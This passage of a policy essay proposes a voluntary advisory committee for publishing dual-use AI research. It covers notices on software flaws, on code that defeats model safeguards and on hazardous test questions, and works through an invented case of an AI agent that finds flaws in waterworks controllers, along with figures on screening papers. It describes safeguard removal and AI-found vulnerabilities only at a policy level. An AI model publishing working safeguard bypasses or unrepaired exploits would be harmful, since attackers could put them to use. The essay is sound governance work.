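2. *Finding software flaws.* Please ask before publishing unrepaired flaws or a working tool for exploiting them. Comparisons of how well different tools perform are not covered.
3. *Removing safeguards.* Please ask before publishing words or code that reliably defeat the safeguards of a model in public use. Success rates and general explanations are not covered.
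4. *Tests of dangerous abilities.* Please ask before publishing hazardous test questions together with their answers. Scores are not covered.

The committee would issue no notice on cheaper or faster training methods, because nobody could identify who would be harmed and an agreement not to publish them might break competition law. Under every notice, the adviser would have to ignore embarrassment and commercial loss.

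The public-domain test needs some adjusting. An adviser should not ask for a cut if a competent researcher could get the same detail from public papers, code or models. But an AI model may also work out a missing step that nobody has published. The adviser could check by giving the shortened paper to a good open-weight model, on a computer with no internet connection, and asking it to fill the gap. The cut is hardly worth making if the model succeeds in an afternoon, and even if it fails, a stronger model might succeed.

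Each piece of advice would have an expiry date, and if the detail it covered appeared elsewhere, the adviser would withdraw the advice that day. Every six months the committee would publish the number of requests for advice, their subjects, the response times and how often researchers followed the advice. Once a year it would check a random sample of published papers to see how many fell under a notice but had been published without anyone asking for advice. The British figures leave out such cases.

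### An invented paper

Suppose four researchers at a university in Leeds have built an AI agent that looks for flaws in the electronic controllers used by waterworks. In a month it has found 14 flaws in equipment from three manufacturers. The researchers want to post their paper on arXiv and submit it to a conference with a deadline in 19 days. One of them remembers the second notice and emails the duty adviser a two-sentence description of the paper, without attaching the draft.

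The adviser rings the next morning and arranges for two specialists to read the draft over a secure connection. One, who used to defend a water company's computers, points out that many operators install updates only during planned maintenance, so a fix may take months to reach them. The other gives a shortened draft to an open-weight model, which reconstructs most of the agent's general design but finds only two of the flaws. The written advice arrives on the fifth working day.

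| Part of the draft | Advice | What the researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the agent finds more flaws than existing tools | Publish | Publish |
| The agent's general design | Publish, because a public model can reconstruct it | Publish |
| Details of the 14 flaws | Wait 90 days for repairs | Wait |
| Records of successful test attacks | Share only with approved researchers | Follow the advice |
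| The agent's code | Share only with approved researchers | Publish it without the part written for water controllers |
| A complaint that a regulator ignored an earlier warning | None, because it is only embarrassing | Publish |

An official the adviser consulted wanted the complaint removed, but the adviser refused to pass the request on. The researchers rejected some of the advice about the code because other groups could use most of the code to test unrelated equipment. The adviser took no further action.

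The paper goes online before the conference deadline, and the details of the flaws follow about three months later. Reviewers can still examine the attack records if the conference adopts the arrangement in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, under which a secure host knows who the researchers are but gives the panel an anonymous package.

Readers learn straight away that AI can find serious flaws in waterworks, and attackers don't get a ready-made list of them. But the delay covers only the 14 flaws, and an attacker could use the published design to build a similar agent that looks for others.

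### Waiting to be asked, or screening everything

The committee could help in Leeds only because somebody emailed it. If it screened every paper, it would not depend on authors to come forward, but it would have much more to read.

Suppose researchers post 10,000 AI papers a month, ten of them hazardous, and a screening program flags 95% of the hazardous papers and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, it would flag nine or ten hazardous papers and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged papers would be hazardous. If a specialist spent two hours on each flagged paper, the committee would need more than six full-time specialists to find those nine or ten. For half of the flags to be correct, the program could flag only about 0.1% of harmless papers.

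A second program could check the flagged papers. If it were just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, about 34 papers would remain, nine of them hazardous. That would be manageable, but two AI models trained on similar text would probably make many of the same mistakes.

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tried two-stage screening on biology papers. The researchers collected 52,713 papers posted on the preprint site bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A search for dangerous organisms, techniques and policy terms kept 2,361 of them, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times, using their titles and abstracts to rate each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. The researchers flagged the 232 papers whose average score reached 3 on at least one criterion.

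If the remaining 1,361 papers were similar, the two stages would flag about 550 of the original 52,713. That is roughly 1%, or 23 a month, which a small committee could read. But nobody knows how many of the 232 were dangerous, because the study had no large-scale human check. It also left out the papers' full text, where the working details usually are. On a standard measure of agreement between the model's repeated runs, none of its 17 criteria reached the level usually considered reliable, and nine fell below the minimum for tentative conclusions. The paper also uses more than one name for some of the criteria.

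Journal staff have flagged a far smaller share of papers. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions as potentially dual-use between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. The American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three manuscripts in a sample of 16,000 for extra security review. The flagging rate in the bioRxiv study is more than 25 times the Nature Publishing Group's. GPT-4.1 may have flagged too many papers, or the editors too few. Rappert thinks the low numbers partly reflect how reviewers identify and assess the risks.

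If hazardous AI papers were as rare as the ones those microbiology journals picked out, about two in 10,000 AI papers would be hazardous. The same 95% screen would then flag more than 260 harmless papers for each hazardous one it caught.

A committee that waits to be asked would read fewer papers but miss more of the hazardous ones. The DSMA Committee reported 111 requests in the year to April 2026, counting those from officials and the public. Suppose that each month researchers ask for advice about three of the ten hazardous AI papers and twelve harmless ones. The adviser would read 15 papers a month instead of 509 but would miss seven hazardous ones, whereas the screen misses one every two months.

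False alarms also do more harm if review is compulsory. In a voluntary system, an adviser who worries about a harmless paper wastes at most a few days of the author's time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that automated classifiers could speed up compulsory review. But with the accuracy and number of papers in the example, almost 500 harmless papers a month could be held up until an official cleared them.

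A sensible compromise would be for arXiv to ask authors uploading a paper whether it falls under a notice, and to give them the adviser's phone number. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar checkbox for biology preprints. Some authors would lie, but the question is mainly for those who haven't thought about misuse. The adviser could also follow up on tips from colleagues and reviewers, as the British Secretary does when he hears about a forthcoming book.

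### Where the design could fail

A notice might show attackers where to look. The four standing notices reveal very little, since anyone planning an attack already knows that toxins and software flaws are dangerous. It is riskier for a paper to say that a particular table was removed. Authors could describe the omission in general terms, and the committee should never circulate a warning about a particular unpublished result. If just knowing that a method works is dangerous, the adviser can only suggest delaying the whole paper, which researchers are much less likely to accept.

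The advisers might also not understand the work. The National Academies quote the scientist Michael Imperiale as saying that most people who review biology papers for security "don't know, really, what the concerns are." AI papers would be even harder to review, because the most important ones describe things nobody has done before. However, an adviser does not have to predict everything a method might lead to. It is easier to judge whether one table would help an attacker more than the rest of the paper does, and who could use a delay to prepare. For a truly new method, even these judgments may be guesswork, and the adviser should say so. Partnership on AI warned that review can create a false sense of security, and authors may well treat "no advice" as proof that a paper is safe.

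Officials or large companies could gradually take over the committee. Officials might present an embarrassing fact as a security risk, and a lab might favour notices that inconvenience its smaller competitors. The voting rules make both harder, and an author who suspected bias could ask for a second opinion. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes sending disputed restrictions to a new committee in which at least half the members had no part in the original decision.

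The funding rule also helps, but a 24-month ban would exclude some of the people who know most, because many AI academics also work for technology companies, as Partnership on AI pointed out. The NeurIPS proposal would also admit staff of national AI safety institutes, whose governments may have their own reasons for wanting to keep a result quiet. No membership rule will fully solve this problem, but the published figures might at least reveal it, for example if advisers nearly always recommended what a department wanted.

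Safety researchers could lose information they need, and their field already does little independent checking. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but cutting methods out of papers would make checking harder. The adviser could ask authors to give the full version to at least one independent team, and others could apply for managed access. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* would also require researchers who disclose an attack method to publish defences with it. These measures would help well-connected defenders most. A volunteer who maintains a small program may never hear that they can apply for access.

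Many researchers would probably never ask the committee. Germany's surveys found about one case per committee in eight years, although the true number is higher because many institutions did not reply. Low awareness seems to explain at least some of this. In the latest survey, the committees' contact people put the visibility of their own committee at under 50% on average, and a quarter put it below 30%.

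A reminder on arXiv would help, but the adviser would probably attract more people by offering useful services, such as helping authors reach a manufacturer, certifying the date of a withheld result and explaining to a journal why a table is missing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that people who find a dangerous ability may publish too early because they have no trusted place to report it. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the researchers went to the Canadian government without any such service, so some authors do want advice, though those who expect to dislike it would still stay away.

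AI systems may also rediscover a withheld result before anyone can prepare for it. If half of all withheld methods stay unknown for four months, as in the earlier example, and the monthly chance of rediscovery is constant, only about 18% would stay unknown for the ten months that Microsoft's team needed to get DNA screening fixed. But a delay can be useful even if it ends early. Some companies will have updated their software by then, and the first person to rediscover the method may not want to hurt anyone. The adviser should therefore contact defenders on the first day, with the author's permission, without waiting for agreement on the cuts.

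The committee would work worst when authors are reluctant to submit papers and others can quickly rediscover the results. The adviser would mostly see papers from careful people, and someone who had never heard of the committee might publish the same result soon afterwards, which better voting rules can't prevent.

### Who should run it?

A government, the AI industry or scientific publishers could set up the committee, and each would reach different people.

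| | National body | Industry body | Journals and arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches best | Universities and companies in one country | Frontier labs that join | Academics everywhere |
| When it sees the work | Whenever the author asks | Early, if companies share it | Usually when the paper is finished |
| Access to secret information | Good | Limited | Almost none |
| Main danger | Pressure from officials | Protection of trade secrets | Authors publish elsewhere |

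An industry body would understand frontier models best and could act quickly. The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members exchange warnings. But *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* notes that companies outside the forum may not share information through it, and university researchers would have little reason to show an unpublished result to a group of large companies.

Publishers reach authors in every country, but they have not done much about dual-use papers. In a survey that *One Study, Two Paths* describes, only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that replied had a written policy on them. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu and horsepox, and in all these cases the editors and advisory bodies eventually favoured publication. They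 may have been right each time. Stricter policies might not help much. Imperiale warned that authors would try other journals until one accepted their work.

A national body can find out what the security services know and reach the people who run hospitals and waterworks. It would have a harder time in the United States, where, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, government policy since 1985 has allowed fundamental research to be either published or classified, with nothing in between. An American author could still leave something out voluntarily, but an official committee would be recommending something the policy doesn't provide for.

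The best arrangement is probably a national committee housed in an academy, with arXiv, conferences and journals sending authors to it. Committees in different countries could accept each other's advice, so that a team split between Leeds and Toronto would have to ask only once. They would first need to agree on what the notices covered. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, publishers and editors who met in September 2025 were still struggling with different definitions of dual-use research, though most of them had dealt with the subject for much longer than AI researchers have.
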